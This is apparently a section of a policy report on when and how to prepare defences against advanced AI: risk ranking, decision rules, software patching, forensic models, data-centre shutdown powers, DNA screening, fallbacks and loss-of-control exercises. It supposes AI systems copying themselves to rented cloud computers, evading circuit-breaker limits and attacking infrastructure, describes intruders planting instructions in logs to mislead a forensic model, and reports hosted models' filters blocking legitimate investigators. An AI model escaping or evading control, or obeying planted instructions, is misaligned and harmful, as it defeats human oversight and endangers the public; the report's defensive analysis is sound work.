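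Early work can also make the help arrive sooner, which reduces t in the formula. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest collecting specialised data for training useful systems and removing the rules that would stop officials from using them.

### The case for waiting

The computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued in 2020 that certain milestones would warn people well before human-level AI arrived. This would make l negative, because the warning would come before the system. If the warning came 24 months before the system was created and h were six months, defenders would have 30 months, more than enough for the 18-month defence. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that people should worry much sooner if there isn't ample time between the warning and AGI. The milestones also have to predict the right ability, which is doubtful when developers can't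 foresee what pretraining will produce.

#### Adaptation buffers

Helen Toner argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that there is time to prepare defences after the first system appears. An ability is usually very expensive when a leading company first develops it, but the cost of reproducing it then falls quickly. Toner calls the period before it spreads widely an *adaptation buffer*. During this time, people know what criminals and terrorists will soon be able to do and can prepare, for example by helping power companies improve their security or by screening orders for synthetic DNA. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had already argued in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* for reducing the harm an ability does at a given level of spread, since controlling its spread gets harder as more developers can build it.

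Toner estimates that something that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. Two years is enough for the defence that takes 18 months to build, if work starts immediately. But Kapoor and Narayanan put the gap between the most advanced AI and publicly available AI at "at most a few months". They count paid online services as well as models that people can download, so the two estimates measure different things. An attacker who can use either kind of model may not have to wait for one that runs on a gaming chip.

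With a four-month buffer, the planner would have to start 14 months before the first system appeared. Toner recommends that developers lengthen the buffer by delaying the release of dangerous abilities, and that researchers lengthen it by getting better at forecasting them. When OpenAI reported that its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats, Toner concluded that the buffer for that ability had already begun.

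The buffer exists only if the first people to have the ability neither misuse it nor lose control of it. Outsiders get a shorter buffer if the developer keeps the system secret, and may get none if a hostile state builds it covertly. Toner acknowledges that very fast progress could make the buffer too short, and does not offer it as an answer to AI systems that escape human control.

#### Slow adoption

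Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will change society slowly, like earlier technologies. In slides for a talk, Narayanan says its transformative effects will take decades, because companies have to develop products and reorganise work, and regulation takes time. But in their 2026 essay, they limit this argument to effects such as job losses. Attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, so misuse can come much sooner, leaving less time to prepare defences.

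They object mainly to sweeping restrictions on AI companies, not to early defence. They want governments to invest now in resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* warns that drastic measures based on fears of superintelligence could make things worse. The 2026 essay cites the US government's attempt to restrict encryption software, which later became the basis of online banking and shopping. A planner can accept this objection and still start immediately on defences that take a long time to build.

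#### Preparing for the wrong threat

Defences that people build before seeing a system may not fit it. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* argues that institutions will have to respond quickly to effects they can't foresee, instead of relying on "the false comfort of prediction". MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that even someone trying hard in 1925 could not have foreseen many of the century's main developments.

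Quantum-resistant encryption carries this risk too. A reader of Aaronson's blog worries that most of the new methods rest on mathematical problems close to those that quantum computers can solve. Aaronson replies that researchers have tried for 30 years to extend Shor's algorithm to these problems, without success. If they succeed, organisations will have to change their encryption again. Another reader, commenting on Aaronson's *More on whether useful quantum computing is "imminent"*, passes on the advice to make encryption easy to replace.

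The objection is weaker if a planner can separate general work from work on a particular threat. Suppose 15 of the 18 months go on staff, spare equipment and legal powers that would help against many attacks, and the other three go on adapting them to the actual system. If the planner finishes the general work before the warning, the four months that follow are enough for the adaptation.

#### Starting a race

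Fear of a rival's hidden system can lead people to build a dangerous system themselves. Allied scientists feared that Germany would get an atomic bomb first, which helped start the American bomb project. Germany never came close to building a bomb, and Allied investigators had strong evidence of this by late 1944. The American project still continued, and the United States used its bombs against Japan.

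Secrecy makes such fears worse. Aaronson recalls that Otto Frisch helped explain nuclear fission in an open journal in February 1939, but when Frisch and Rudolf Peierls estimated in March 1940 how much uranium a bomb would need, they sent the result only through military channels. Aaronson warns that researchers may already have stopped publishing estimates of what a quantum computer would need to break encryption. Some leading quantum companies reason that they should build such a computer openly before China or Russia builds one in secret. Aaronson compares this to the arguments AI companies have made for moving faster.

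The timing calculation supports building defences early, but it gives no reason to build the threatening system first, which could bring the harm forward for everyone. People often combine the two aims. The 2026 essay *AI is not normal technology* argues that the West must not slow its defensive abilities, and then that it must keep control over the technology's direction. Planners can reduce the risk of a race by choosing defences that a rival would not mistake for an attack, such as backup power for hospitals.

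#### Tiny probabilities

Etzioni also compares fear of AI to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward justifies believing in God. A one-in-a-billion chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight expected deaths. If we also count 10^20 people who might live in the future, the expected loss rises to 100 billion lives. Almost any expense then seems justified, including spending on measures that work against each other, since a defence might also have a tiny chance of causing a catastrophe.

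This objection is a good reason not to fund a defence just because someone can imagine a vast harm, but it is much weaker when the probability is substantial. OpenAI's published tests already show that a system can build working exploits for unknown software flaws, so preparing for such exploits does not mean betting on a remote possibility. The objection is stronger against spending heavily on defences against a superintelligence that hides perfectly, because that probability is estimated by multiplying several guesses.

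### The values behind the disagreement

None of these writers uses b, h and l, so the table interprets their arguments:

| View | Preparation time, b | Time to harm, h | Detection lag, l |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Long, partly because people put off the decision | Possibly very short | Experts may never agree that the time has come |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | Long for treaties and institutions, shorter for research | Short once AI speeds up science | Less important, because some opportunities close before creation |
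| Etzioni | Shorter than the notice that milestones give | Long enough to respond | Negative, because the warning comes first |
| Toner | Short enough to fit the buffer, if people start at once | Months or years, while the ability spreads | Near zero, or negative with good forecasts |
| Kapoor and Narayanan | Long, so governments should invest now | Decades for most economic effects, but possibly months for misuse | Less important, because resilience helps whatever the source |

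The evidence from 2026 suggests that h can be very short. The recorded attack on Hugging Face began only four weeks after OpenAI started training the main model, and the warning time was about minus one week. But the damage was limited, and a single accident during a test is weak evidence of how long a criminal would need to cause a disaster. For attackers who have to wait for public access, Kapoor and Narayanan's estimate suggests a few months, plus the time to plan an attack.

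Detection lags of several weeks or months are also realistic. OpenAI took nearly eight weeks after the first odd behaviour to connect its agents with Hugging Face, and METR's second review of Anthropic appeared almost four months after the date it covered. If h is six months, a four-month lag leaves two months of warning. Etzioni's negative lag is possible for abilities that improve steadily on public tests, but less likely for those that nobody measures.

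Some defences take much longer to prepare than others. A company can install an urgent software update in days, so even a short warning may be enough for that defence. The June executive order gives agencies about four and a half years for the first part of the encryption change, although officials have known for decades what to replace. International rules can be slower still. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) warns that leading AI laboratories can alter global security faster than governments can design regulations.

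These values support Yudkowsky's conclusion for slow defences, even if people would recognise an alarm. If a defence takes four and a half years, a planner with Toner's two-year buffer still has to start two and a half years before the first system appears.

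## Choosing defences without knowing whether the system exists

Planners who have to start early must decide what to build with a limited budget and no agreed probability that the system exists. For such choices, governments usually rank risks by how likely and how harmful they are. This works much better for floods and storms, which have long records, than for an AI system that may not exist.

### Ranking risks by likelihood and impact

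The UK government keeps a classified list of the most serious dangers to the country, the National Security Risk Assessment, and publishes a version of it as the National Risk Register. For each risk, officials describe a reasonable worst case, estimate its likelihood and impact, and plot it on a grid. The risk's position on the grid helps them decide whether it needs its own plan.

Under older official guidance published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), officials included only risks that could credibly occur within two years. They generally needed evidence of at least a 1-in-100,000 chance in the next year or, for an attack, evidence that someone had the intent and the ability to carry it out. They could also leave out a risk if they had too little evidence to assess it.

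Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that such rules exclude the novel and highly uncertain risks that advanced AI poses. The demand for evidence is harder to meet than the likelihood floor, because outsiders have little evidence about an undisclosed system or a covert project. Even a perfectly hidden superintelligence would reach the floor if we guessed a 0.1% chance that it exists and a 1% chance that, if it does, it causes a disaster within the year. A two-year horizon is also too short for any defence that takes longer than that to build.

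According to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), officials now look five years ahead for accidents and natural hazards, but still only two years ahead for malicious risks such as cyberattacks, because these change faster. That makes long forecasts of malicious risks less trustworthy, but it is a poor reason to delay defences that take a long time to build.

The government also classes AI as a *chronic* risk, a long-term pressure like climate change, and assesses it separately from sudden emergencies. In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. The minister, Dan Jarvis, replied that the existing register already treated AI as a chronic risk (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Officials must show how AI could worsen each sudden emergency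 on the list, but this requirement doesn't cover an emergency that a capable AI system could itself cause.

A longer horizon would not make the likelihoods easier to estimate. The 2021 House of Lords committee report *Preparing for Extreme Risks* warns that they can be uncertain by a factor of ten or more, especially for malicious risks. The 2026 grid has five likelihood bands, and a probability known only to lie between 0.9% and 9% could fall into any of three. A risk's rank may then depend mainly on which figure an official picks from that range.

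### The influenza plan that did not fit COVID-19

Ranking risks can fail even when the top risk deserves its place. From 2005 until just before the COVID-19 pandemic, UK assessments consistently ranked pandemic influenza first. In 2018, officials told a new health secretary that the chance of a pandemic was 3% a year, because there had been three in the twentieth century, and that the reasonable worst case was 750,000 deaths.

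The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* explains how this scenario came to represent every pandemic. The 2019 assessment assumed 820,000 deaths from pandemic influenza but only 200 from any other new infectious disease, a figure based on the SARS outbreak of 2002–03. No scenario covered a new disease other than influenza that spread as widely as influenza, as COVID-19 did. By January 2023, COVID-19 had killed about 211,000 people in the UK, according to a Lords debate in Parallel Parliament (2023).

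The country's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011. Officials assumed that nobody could stop a new virus from spreading, so they concentrated on coping with the sick and the dead. They had no plans for contact tracing, quarantine or border screening on the scale that COVID-19 required. Supporters of the strategy had thought it would adapt to other diseases, and described it as "ready for flu, ready for anything", but officials virtually abandoned it when COVID-19 arrived.

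UK officials' mistake was to prepare for the leading scenario, an influenza pandemic, and assume that the preparations would fit the others. Their estimate for influenza was reasonable, since experts across the Western world considered it the greatest pandemic threat, and the UK Covid-19 Inquiry still does. Matt Hancock, the health secretary when COVID-19 arrived, thought the failure to plan for stopping the disease did more damage than the focus on influenza. If he was right, a longer list of scenarios would have helped only if officials had also asked what could prevent each one.

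Planning for more scenarios takes more resources. Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's emergency planning secretariat at the time, told the inquiry that it did not realistically have the capacity to prepare for several kinds of pandemic. The health department's most senior official, Christopher Wormald, described a less demanding approach, which is to build flexible abilities that people can combine once they know which disease they face. For AI, a planner has to judge how much to spend on general abilities like these and how much on defences against one particular kind of system.

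### Five ways to choose

Under *deep uncertainty*, experts cannot agree on probabilities, so a plan must work across many possible futures. Suppose a planner can do nothing, buy general measures such as backup power and trained response teams, or buy those plus specialised measures against one kind of AI system. The table gives invented losses, including the cost of the measures. *Regret* is the extra loss compared with the best choice the planner could have made knowing the truth.

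| Choice | Loss if the system exists | Loss if it does not | Regret if it exists | Regret if it does not | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No measures | 100 | 0 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| General measures | 60 | 5 | 20 | 5 | 20 |
| Specialised measures | 40 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 30 |

**Expected loss.** The planner multiplies each loss by its probability and adds the results. If p is the probability that the system exists, the expected loss is 100p with no measures, 5 + 55p with general measures and 30 + 10p with specialised ones. If p is 20%, these come to 20, 16 and 32. General measures have the lowest expected loss when p is between about 11% and 56%, so two analysts who put it at 15% and 50% would both recommend them.

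Evidence matters to this choice when it changes which measures are better. In the earlier worked example, silence lowered the probability that the system exists from 20% to 12%, which leaves general measures slightly ahead. A signal raised it to 71%, where specialised measures are better, at 37 against 44 for general ones.

A planner who won't assign any probability to the system's existence can use **minimax regret**, which means choosing the option with the smallest maximum regret. Here that option is general measures, with a maximum regret of 20. A planner who minimised the worst loss instead would choose specialised measures, because their worst loss is 40, compared with 60 or 100 for the other options. They would make this choice even if the system almost certainly did not exist.

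**No-regret measures** are worth having whether or not the system exists. The general measures in the table don't quite qualify, because they cost 5 units and bring no benefit if there is no system. But if backup power also prevented 6 units of damage from ordinary blackouts, they would be better than no measures in either case. No-regret measures are also easier to defend politically. David Spiegelhalter and Alexandra Freeman, two Cambridge experts on risk, told the House of Lords committee that voters may think it wasteful to prepare for a disaster that never comes.

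**Insurance against the worst case.** Here the planner pays a modest, known cost to make the worst outcome less bad. If a measure costs c when the system does not exist and saves s when it does, it pays for itself on average when

p > c / (c + s)

General measures cost 5 if the system doesn't exist and save 40 if it does, so they are worth taking when the probability that it exists is above 5/45, or about 11%. Moving from general to specialised measures costs another 25 if the system doesn't exist and saves another 20 if it does, so the threshold for that step is 25/45, or about 56%. A planner may reasonably act at lower probabilities if a loss of 100 would be unrecoverable, just as people insure their houses even though the insurer expects to profit.

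In a **plan with signposts**, planners start with measures that make sense now and decide in advance which observations will lead them to change the plan. According to Mengesha and colleagues, this approach already shapes flood protection in the Netherlands and defence planning in the United States.

Suppose the planner starts from a probability of 20%, adopts general measures and will upgrade to specialised ones if the indicator from the earlier example appears. If the upgrade works in time, the average loss is 15, compared with 16 for keeping the general measures regardless. If the upgrade always comes too late, it adds 25 to the planner's losses without preventing the loss of 60, and the average rises to 19.5. Signposts therefore help only with measures that take less time to prepare than the signal allows.

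### How one number changes the answer

The case for general measures depends on the figures in the table. Suppose specialised measures work better than the planner thought and cut the loss to 10, not 40, if the system exists. The regret of having only general measures is then 50, while the maximum regret of specialised ones is still 30, so specialised measures become the minimax-regret choice.

Minimising expected loss can lead to a different choice from minimising maximum regret. With the new figure, general measures still have the lowest expected loss if the probability that the system exists is between about 11% and 33%. A planner who puts it at 20% should therefore buy general measures, even though minimax regret favours the specialised ones. Since refusing to state a probability can change the decision, planners should check whether it does before they give up on estimating one.

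Under minimax regret, adding an option that the planner would reject can also change the choice between the others. For example, the original figures could include a fourth option, closing most of the country's large data centres, with a loss of 5 if the system exists and 90 if it does not. A planner using the rule would reject this option because its maximum regret is 90. But it lowers the best possible loss if the system exists from 40 to 5, which raises the maximum regret of general measures from 20 to 55 and that of specialised measures from 30 to only 35. The planner would therefore switch from general to specialised measures. Expected loss does not have this problem, but a planner who uses minimax regret should list only options that are really available.

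### Rating government capabilities across many scenarios

The table has one threat and three options, but a government has to consider dozens of each. *Capability-based planning* starts from what a government must be able to do and tests each ability against a wide range of scenarios. Defence ministries and emergency agencies have used it for years, and Public Safety Canada's *National Risk Profile Methodology* combines it with a 30-year outlook.

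In August 2026, Mengesha and colleagues tried the method on AI. In one example, they list what a government would need if an unreleased model copied itself to rented cloud computers today: someone to detect it, an agency in charge, and the legal power to have it shut down. These requirements are the same however likely the scenario is.

They built scenarios in four classes: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological threats and AI-assisted cyberattacks. Within each class they chose three yes-or-no questions and looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations of answers. For cyberattacks, the questions were whether somebody intended the harm, whether only a few actors had access to the AI, and whether the AI acted without human approval. Where several scenarios fitted, they took the most severe. They wanted variety, so they did not select scenarios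 by likelihood. The resulting library had fewer than 30 scenarios.

They then defined a government capability as an action applied to a target, such as containing an AI system's deployment, and listed 65 of them. For each capability in each scenario, raters answered three yes-or-no questions. Does the scenario call for it? Could a competent government improvise it in time? Would the response fail without it? They also scored its effectiveness and its harmful side effects from one to three. Finally, the team counted the share of scenarios in which each capability passed various tests:

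| Decision rule | What the capability must do in a scenario |
|---|---|
| No-regret | Help at least partly, without severe side effects |
| Decisive only | Change the course of the crisis, without severe side effects |
| Do no harm | Help at least partly, at a cost of only money and effort |
| No substitute | Help at least partly, in a response that would fail without it |
| Worst case | Pass the "no substitute" test where human survival is at stake |

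The term "no-regret" is looser here than in its strict sense, because a capability can pass the test even if it would not be worth its cost without a crisis.

Most of the rules ranked the capabilities in nearly the same order. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries came at or near the top under almost all of them. The exception was the "decisive only" rule. Coordination helps in many crises but seldom resolves them, so mobilising institutions passed in 4% of scenarios under this rule, while containing an AI system's deployment passed in 32%, the highest share.

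Loss-of-control scenarios were the most demanding. In some of them, the raters judged up to 12 of the 13 capabilities they assessed to be indispensable, while biological scenarios required few. If a response really needs 12 capabilities, and a government has an independent 90% chance of having each one, it has a 28% chance of having them all. If the response needs only three, the chance is 73%.

This weakens the case for general measures against loss of control, because an incomplete set may achieve very little. Suppose general measures in the original table cut the loss only to 90 instead of 60. They would then not be the single best choice at any probability. The planner should buy nothing if the probability is below 33%, and buy the specialised measures if it is above that.

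### What so small a pilot can support

The team did the rating itself and rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice. Mengesha and colleagues say the ranking is tentative and the numbers are illustrative. The pilot shows that a small group can carry out the method, and it suggests questions for a larger study. A government can't use it to decide which capabilities to buy, because any of the 52 unrated ones might rank higher.

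The agreement between decision rules is also weaker evidence than it seems, because all the rules use the same ratings and four of the five accept any capability that helps at least partly. If the raters overestimated how much coordination helps, it would rank too high under all four. The fifth rule, which required more than partial help, gave a very different order. In a library of this size, 4% is a single scenario, so one changed rating could double the figure or reduce it to zero.

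The figure of 12 out of 13 could be too low, because the unrated capabilities might include others that are indispensable, or too high, because people under pressure find substitutes that planners did not think of. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, the British armed forces supplied planning and logistics that civilian bodies lacked, although witnesses told the House of Lords committee that the country had been fortunate in this. A government should take the figure as a reason to rehearse a complete loss-of-control response and see where it breaks down, but the figure does not show that a government with 11 of the 12 capabilities would fail.

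The raters thought that a government would generally have to prepare all but one of the 13 capabilities before a crisis, a finding that depends less on exact scores. The gap between what scenarios called for and what a government could improvise was widest for loss of control, at 62%, and narrowest for cyberattacks, at 36%. This fits the timing argument for starting early, though it is the judgement of a few people about events that have never happened.

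### How a list of scenarios can hide a probability

The results depend on which scenarios are included. When the US government drew up 15 National Planning Scenarios, 12 involved terrorism, and the resulting list of capabilities was heavily weighted towards it. Mengesha and colleagues reduce this problem by choosing their questions in advance and publishing them, so that critics can see what shaped the library. They accept that another team would have chosen other questions, and that the method can't find a need that no scenario contains.

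A list of scenarios can also imply probabilities that the planner never states. A planner who gives every scenario equal weight treats a threat that appears in 12 of 15 as 80% likely. Suppose a planner applies the original table to ten scenarios and averages the losses. If the system exists in one of the ten (an implied probability of 10%), doing nothing is best, with an average loss of 10 against 10.5 for general measures. If it exists in two (20%), general measures are best, and if it exists in eight (80%), specialised ones are.

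The AI pilot has a version of this problem, which matters for a planner who does not know whether a capable system exists. Its library contains only AI crises, so it has no equivalent of the table's column for a world without the system. It can show which capabilities would help most in a crisis, but not whether they are worth the money if none occurs. The team did compare its scenarios with five possible worlds that the UK government drew up for 2030. Every scenario could occur in at least two of them, but most could not occur in the one called "Slow Burn", in which AI progresses slowly.

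Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights are not neutral, but argue that explicit weights would bring back the predictions they set out to avoid. But a planner can state a range instead of a single figure, such as "We recommend general measures if the probability is between 11% and 56%." A critic can then argue that the probability lies outside the range or dispute one of the losses. The same kind of judgement is harder to see in a list of equally weighted scenarios.

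The list also needs a date for its next review. The US scenarios were written in the mid-2000s and continued to shape the country's list of capabilities long after the threats had changed.

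## What to build first, and how long each defence takes

A planner has to spend the budget on specific defences, such as software repairs, backup radios or a rehearsed plan, and each takes a different amount of time to prepare. Few organisations have published how long this work takes, so many of the times below are assumptions, labelled as such.

### Finding and repairing software flaws

An AI system that breaks into computers usually needs a flaw in their software. Defenders can use a strong model to find such flaws first and repair them. This helps only when the task T involves breaking in, but then it helps in all four cases, because no attacker can use a repaired flaw.

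The best-known effort is Anthropic's Project Glasswing. In April 2026 the company gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, which the public could not use. In June it announced that about 150 more would join (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. When the model flags a possible flaw, security specialists try to reproduce it and then report it to the project's *maintainers*, who are often volunteers. The maintainers write a *patch*, or corrected code, and users install it. The finder normally keeps the flaw secret for up to 90 days so that users can install the patch before attackers read about the flaw.

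The search has gone well. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software within weeks. In the open-source projects, reviewers checked 1,752 flaws that the model had rated as serious and found that 91% were real and 62% were serious.

Repairs have been much slower. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports a count by Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck. In early November, Anthropic's public ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to maintainers. Anthropic had added 4,613 findings since September, but only 15 were marked as fixed in that time.

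The ledger probably overstates the problem. Anthropic says the ledger misses some patches that maintainers release unannounced, and some of the reports do not describe real flaws. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program cURL, received 45 reports and had analysed 34 by early November. Of those, 19 were not vulnerabilities, and he had confirmed six as low severity. But maintainers still have to spend time on false reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

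A single flaw can be fixed within days. Crypto Valley Journal's *Critical XRP bug* (2026) describes a flaw that would have let an attacker create trillions of units of the cryptocurrency XRP. A security company's AI agent found it, the company reported it on 22 September, and the developers released a fix three days later. When they published the details two weeks after that, more than 80% of the main computers that validate transactions had installed the fix.

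Anthropic's two-week average for patching a serious flaw is a poor guide to how long a backlog will take. Maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported by May, and the average presumably covers only those 75, which leaves out the slowest repairs.

Companies that fix their own code don't have to wait for volunteers. Businesses using another Anthropic tool patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. A hospital that buys its software has to wait for the supplier to release each patch, then test and install it. It can prepare by listing the software it uses, shortening its tests and practising how to reverse a bad update. It can also require a second proof of identity at login, which helps even before a patch exists. We assume this work takes nine months.

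Hurried repairs can cause failures, as apparently happened in the November outage at the US National Security Agency. A hidden model may also find flaws that the defenders' model misses. If the hidden model could exploit 50 flaws in a system, and defenders found and repaired 90% of them, it could still exploit the other five.

The advantage of early access doesn't last long either. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which got a perfect score on ExploitBench, about five months after Glasswing began. In August 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated that Chinese organisations would be able to widely deploy a model as capable as Mythos by the end of the year. By that estimate, American defenders had about four months, nearly all of which have passed.

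IFP also proposes two much larger repair projects, neither of which could finish in time if it started only after a warning. "Operation Patchlight" would spend three years finding and patching flaws in open-source code. The "Great Refactor" would use AI to translate hundreds of millions of lines of important code into Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors. The goal is to secure the most important software before 2030.

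### A forensic model that defenders run themselves

Hugging Face had to use an open-weight model to analyse July's attack because the safety filters on hosted models treated its investigators like intruders. It ran the model, GLM-5.2, on its own computers, so it also did not have to send the stolen passwords and keys to another company. It advises other defenders to choose and test such a model before an incident.

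The organisation also needs suitable hardware, complete activity logs and staff who have practised on an old incident. Preparing all this might take three months, but that figure is an assumption. One commenter on Hugging Face's post says GLM-5.2 runs on four small desktop AI computers, which would put it within reach of many hospitals. A planner should test this before relying on it.

Some developers offer an alternative. Anthropic, for example, has a programme that lets approved security professionals use its models without certain safeguards. A defender should apply before an attack, but would still have to send the evidence to an outside company.

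A forensic model is most useful against an uncontrolled system, or any attack whose source is unknown. It can't find a covert project that has not yet attacked anyone. It usually can't prevent the first break-in either, but if it helps the first victim understand the attack within hours instead of days, others have more time to protect themselves. IFP wants organisations to run the analysis continuously, so that it also detects intruders. It also wants internet, cloud and financial companies to pool their records, which could reveal a single campaign against thousands of targets, but the systems for pooling them do not exist yet.

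The model can only analyse records that the organisation kept and the intruder did not alter. An intruder might also write instructions into the logs to mislead the model, just as researchers hide instructions in decoy servers to expose AI attackers. A person should therefore check its main conclusions against the original records.

### Finding and cutting off computing

To stop an AI system that is already running, defenders must find the machines it uses, have the authority to order them disconnected, and reach someone who can do it. It is usually better to cut the network connection before the power, because this stops the system from acting elsewhere and preserves evidence in the machines' memory.

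The cheapest preparation is a list of names and phone numbers for people at cloud companies, AI developers and electricity suppliers who will answer at night and can act immediately. Putting it together should take about a month, though that figure is an assumption, and somebody has to call the numbers regularly to check that they still work.

Legal authority takes much longer to put in place. The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would let a minister direct data centres and other essential services to act against an imminent or live threat to national security (UK government, *Power to direct regulated entities*). The government introduced the bill on 12 November 2025 (House of Commons, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes*, 2025) and was still adding to it on 19 October 2026 (Telecompaper, *UK govt moves to enhance protections against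 AI cyber threats*). Even after Parliament passes the bill, officials will have to write further regulations and give operators time to prepare, according to Gowling WLG's *Regulating data centres*.

The bill would also make providers report incidents sooner. techUK's *What are the key areas of focus* describes a first notice within 24 hours, a full report within 72 hours, and alerts from data centres to customers likely to have been affected.

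These duties would not apply to small sites. Travers Smith's *The UK's new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* gives a threshold of 1 megawatt of computing equipment for most data centres and 10 megawatts for those that serve only their owner's business. Those thresholds correspond to roughly 1,000 and 10,000 H100-equivalents. A developer could apparently train a model in its own 9-megawatt building without being covered, and running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it.

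Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems* describes an amendment that would let a minister shut down a data centre or an AI system that posed a catastrophic risk. Operators would have to install the necessary equipment and hold regular exercises. They would get as much notice as possible and could challenge the order in the High Court. These safeguards protect companies from misuse of the power, but a court case could take longer than the attack.

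The UK government rejected the idea of a "kill switch" in September. According to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack* (2026), a spokesperson said that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models there would not stop people from developing or misusing them elsewhere. This objection is strong if the system runs abroad, but much weaker if an uncontrolled system is in a British data centre, where a shutdown could at least stop that copy. A national shutdown power would also help with an undisclosed or unrecognised system in Britain, but not with another state's covert project.

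Operators could install some controls without waiting for a new law. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) recommends automatic *circuit-breakers* for accidents, modelled on the rules that halt trading when share prices fall too fast. For example, a cloud company could freeze any account that suddenly rents a thousand machines. A system that is deliberately evading control could learn to stay below the limit, so for that case Gruetzemacher recommends a separate series of increasingly severe measures that officials would have to authorise.

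### Screening DNA orders and other physical controls

Someone who uses AI to design a dangerous virus still has to make it, and may order the DNA from a company that builds it to specification. Screening means the company checks who the customer is and compares the requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms. When the task is biological, screening can help in all four cases, because the company doesn't need to know whether an AI system was involved.

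In August, IFP was still urging Congress to require screening. One company might add screening in three months, while a national law might take two years. Both figures are assumptions, and the second is loosely based on the British bill.

A buyer could get round the checks by splitting an order between companies or ordering from one that does not screen. AI may also make the comparison less reliable. IFP notes that current models can design working viral genomes, and a new design may not closely resemble anything on the list.

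Experts still disagree about how much AI helps beginners make biological weapons. IFP says that the measured effect was not significant as of mid-2025, but that models have since improved on every biology benchmark. It argues for starting on defences now because attackers mainly lack knowledge, which AI can supply, while defenders mainly lack factories and equipment, which take time to build.

Planners should therefore also prepare for a virus that gets past screening. IFP recommends keeping reserves of respirators and medicines, paying factories to stay ready to make new treatments, and spending $80 million a year on looking for unfamiliar pathogens in wastewater and in samples from travellers and patients. A regional stock of respirators might take five months to order and deliver, though that figure is an assumption. It would help in any airborne pandemic, so it may be worth buying whether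 or not a capable system exists.

Physical controls can also limit what an AI system does with machines. Gruetzemacher suggests hardware that makes a robot or drone reject commands that lack an authorised person's cryptographic approval. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes crisis exercises at RAND in which some players wanted physical shutdown switches built into such machines. A compromised robot might ignore a software command to stop. These controls are easier to include in new machines than to add to the millions already in use.

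### Running power, payments and communications by hand

A fallback keeps a service going at a lower level when its computers are off or can't be trusted. For example, grid engineers operate switches by hand, hospitals use generators and paper records, shops take cash, and officials talk by radio. Fallbacks help in all four cases, even if nobody identifies the attacker, and they also help in an ordinary storm. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) makes a similar case for building resilience whatever course AI takes.

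Fallbacks also make a shut-off power easier to use. Gruetzemacher points out that leaders are more likely to order a drastic shutdown if they know that people will still have food, medicine and electricity. Without fallbacks, cutting off a region's network or electricity could kill hospital patients whom the AI system had not harmed.

The players in all four RAND exercises wanted backups for critical services such as finance, food and health care. In one exercise, they also pointed out that they couldn't rely on ordinary telephone and internet links once AI agents had spread through them. Smith and colleagues give no preparation times, so we assume eight months for emergency radios and offline payments, and 18 months for generators and manual controls at several hospitals. New power lines would take far too long. They need about ten years on average, according to a US Department of Energy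 review cited by IFP.

Fallbacks often fail for mundane reasons. If an AI system cuts off grid power for a week, a hospital with three days of generator fuel has no electricity for the last four. Hospitals that share a fuel supplier may all run out together. Backup copies that stay connected to the main network can be damaged in the same attack, and staff may never have worked without their computers. A hospital can find many of these problems by running one department on its fallback for a day.

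### Plans and exercises for loss of control

Somebody has to decide when to use these defences. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control incident should trigger an emergency response. Some published scales could be a starting point. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) defines an AI catastrophe as an incident that could be expected to kill at least dozens of people or cause billions of dollars of damage. This definition is useful for classifying incidents, but a government that waited for harm on this scale would act too late. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* uses numbered levels of severity. Corrective measures no longer work at level 5, so a plan has to start well below it.

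RAND's exercises show what officials may find missing. Each took two hours, and the 10 to 16 players needed no preparation. They acted as the US president's security advisers after a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, water and power had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. At first nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the scenario, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world.

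The players' choices depended heavily on whom they blamed for the attack. If China had attacked, they wanted to prepare for a wider conflict, perhaps over Taiwan. If an uncontrolled AI system was responsible, they wanted China's help in locking down networks. Doing both would be very hard, so a plan should begin with steps that make sense in either case. The players suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and drones.

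These exercises were discussions among 50 people in total, 17 of them current or former government officials and the rest analysts. They can reveal gaps, such as the lack of a plan for shutting down selected systems, but they don't show that any proposed measure would work. I assume a planner could organise a similar exercise in about a month, and complete a written plan and rehearse it twice in about four months.

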